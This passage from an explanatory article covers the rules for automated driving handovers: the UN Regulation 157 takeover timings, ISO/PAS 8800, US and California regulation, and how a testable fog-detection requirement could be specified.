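They also reject cautiously, since the perception network might have handled many of those tunnels and showers without an error. Each handover interrupts a driver who may have been reading. On a motorway with a tunnel every few kilometres, the driver would spend much of the trip taking control and handing it back.

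### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of Level 3 driving. It first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h. The system has to recognise every situation in which it must return control to the driver, and the manufacturer has to declare what types of situation these are. The system also needs a strategy for conditions that shorten its detection range. It could, for example, refuse to switch on, slow down or return control to the driver.

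For a planned event, which is known to the system in advance, the regulation requires the system to prompt the driver to take over early enough that the car could stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather, the system must prompt the driver as soon as it detects the event. In both cases the car must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond before it begins its own emergency stop, a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s².

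If a system has to hand control to the driver before a tunnel, it must request the handover about 200 m before the entrance at 60 km/h, because the car covers 167 m in the ten seconds the driver has to take over and needs another 35 m to stop. At 130 km/h, the distance is about 520 m. A car with a map can easily do this because it knows where the tunnel is. Fog is harder because the ten seconds start only when the system detects it, and at 130 km/h the car can travel 360 m in that time unless it slows down. During those ten seconds, the car also needs steering that doesn't come from the network whose output was rejected.

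The regulation sets no maximum miss rate or false alarm rate for recognising fog, rain or an unfamiliar scene, although it contains other numbers, including the ten seconds and a forward detection range of at least 46 m for a system limited to 60 km/h. The manufacturer describes its strategy, and the approval authority and its technical experts assess it. Two systems could therefore both comply even if one recognises fog much earlier than the other.

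ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on matters such as safety requirements for a trained component, the data used to train and test it, the argument that it is safe, and monitoring after release. Under this guidance, developers of a rejection gate should state what the gate has to achieve and support the claim with evidence. Developers set the target themselves, since the specification has no general pass mark, such as a minimum AUROC or true positive rate. The specification is not itself a law.

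The United States doesn't apply the UN regulation. In 2024, it had no federal regulations specifically for autonomous vehicles, although they had to meet broader safety rules (Krisher, 2024). As of July 31, 2026, a first national performance standard was still "taking shape", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). NHTSA was supporting it through a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium linked to SAE, the engineering society. The agency had also adopted an interim rule that makes exemptions from existing vehicle standards more flexible, but that rule concerns access to the road and doesn't require tests of how a car recognises its limits.

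AI Directory described California rules, planned for July 2026, that address what happens after a driverless car gets in the way. They require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let emergency officials order driverless cars to stay out of an area. The 30-second limit applies to the company's staff, so a company could meet it every time even if its cars stop needlessly or fail to notice smoke.

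For now, US regulators judge a system like Tesla's mainly through defect investigations after crashes. In the July letter, NHTSA asks whether FSD alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond", but doesn't specify how many seconds that is. A testable requirement would have to be much more specific. It might require an alert at least five seconds before visibility falls below 100 m, on 99% of entries into fog, with no more than one false alarm in ten hours of clear driving. Showing that a system meets the 99% requirement would take about 300 independent fog entries without a late alert, and the manufacturer would have to repeat the test for glare, dust and smoke.
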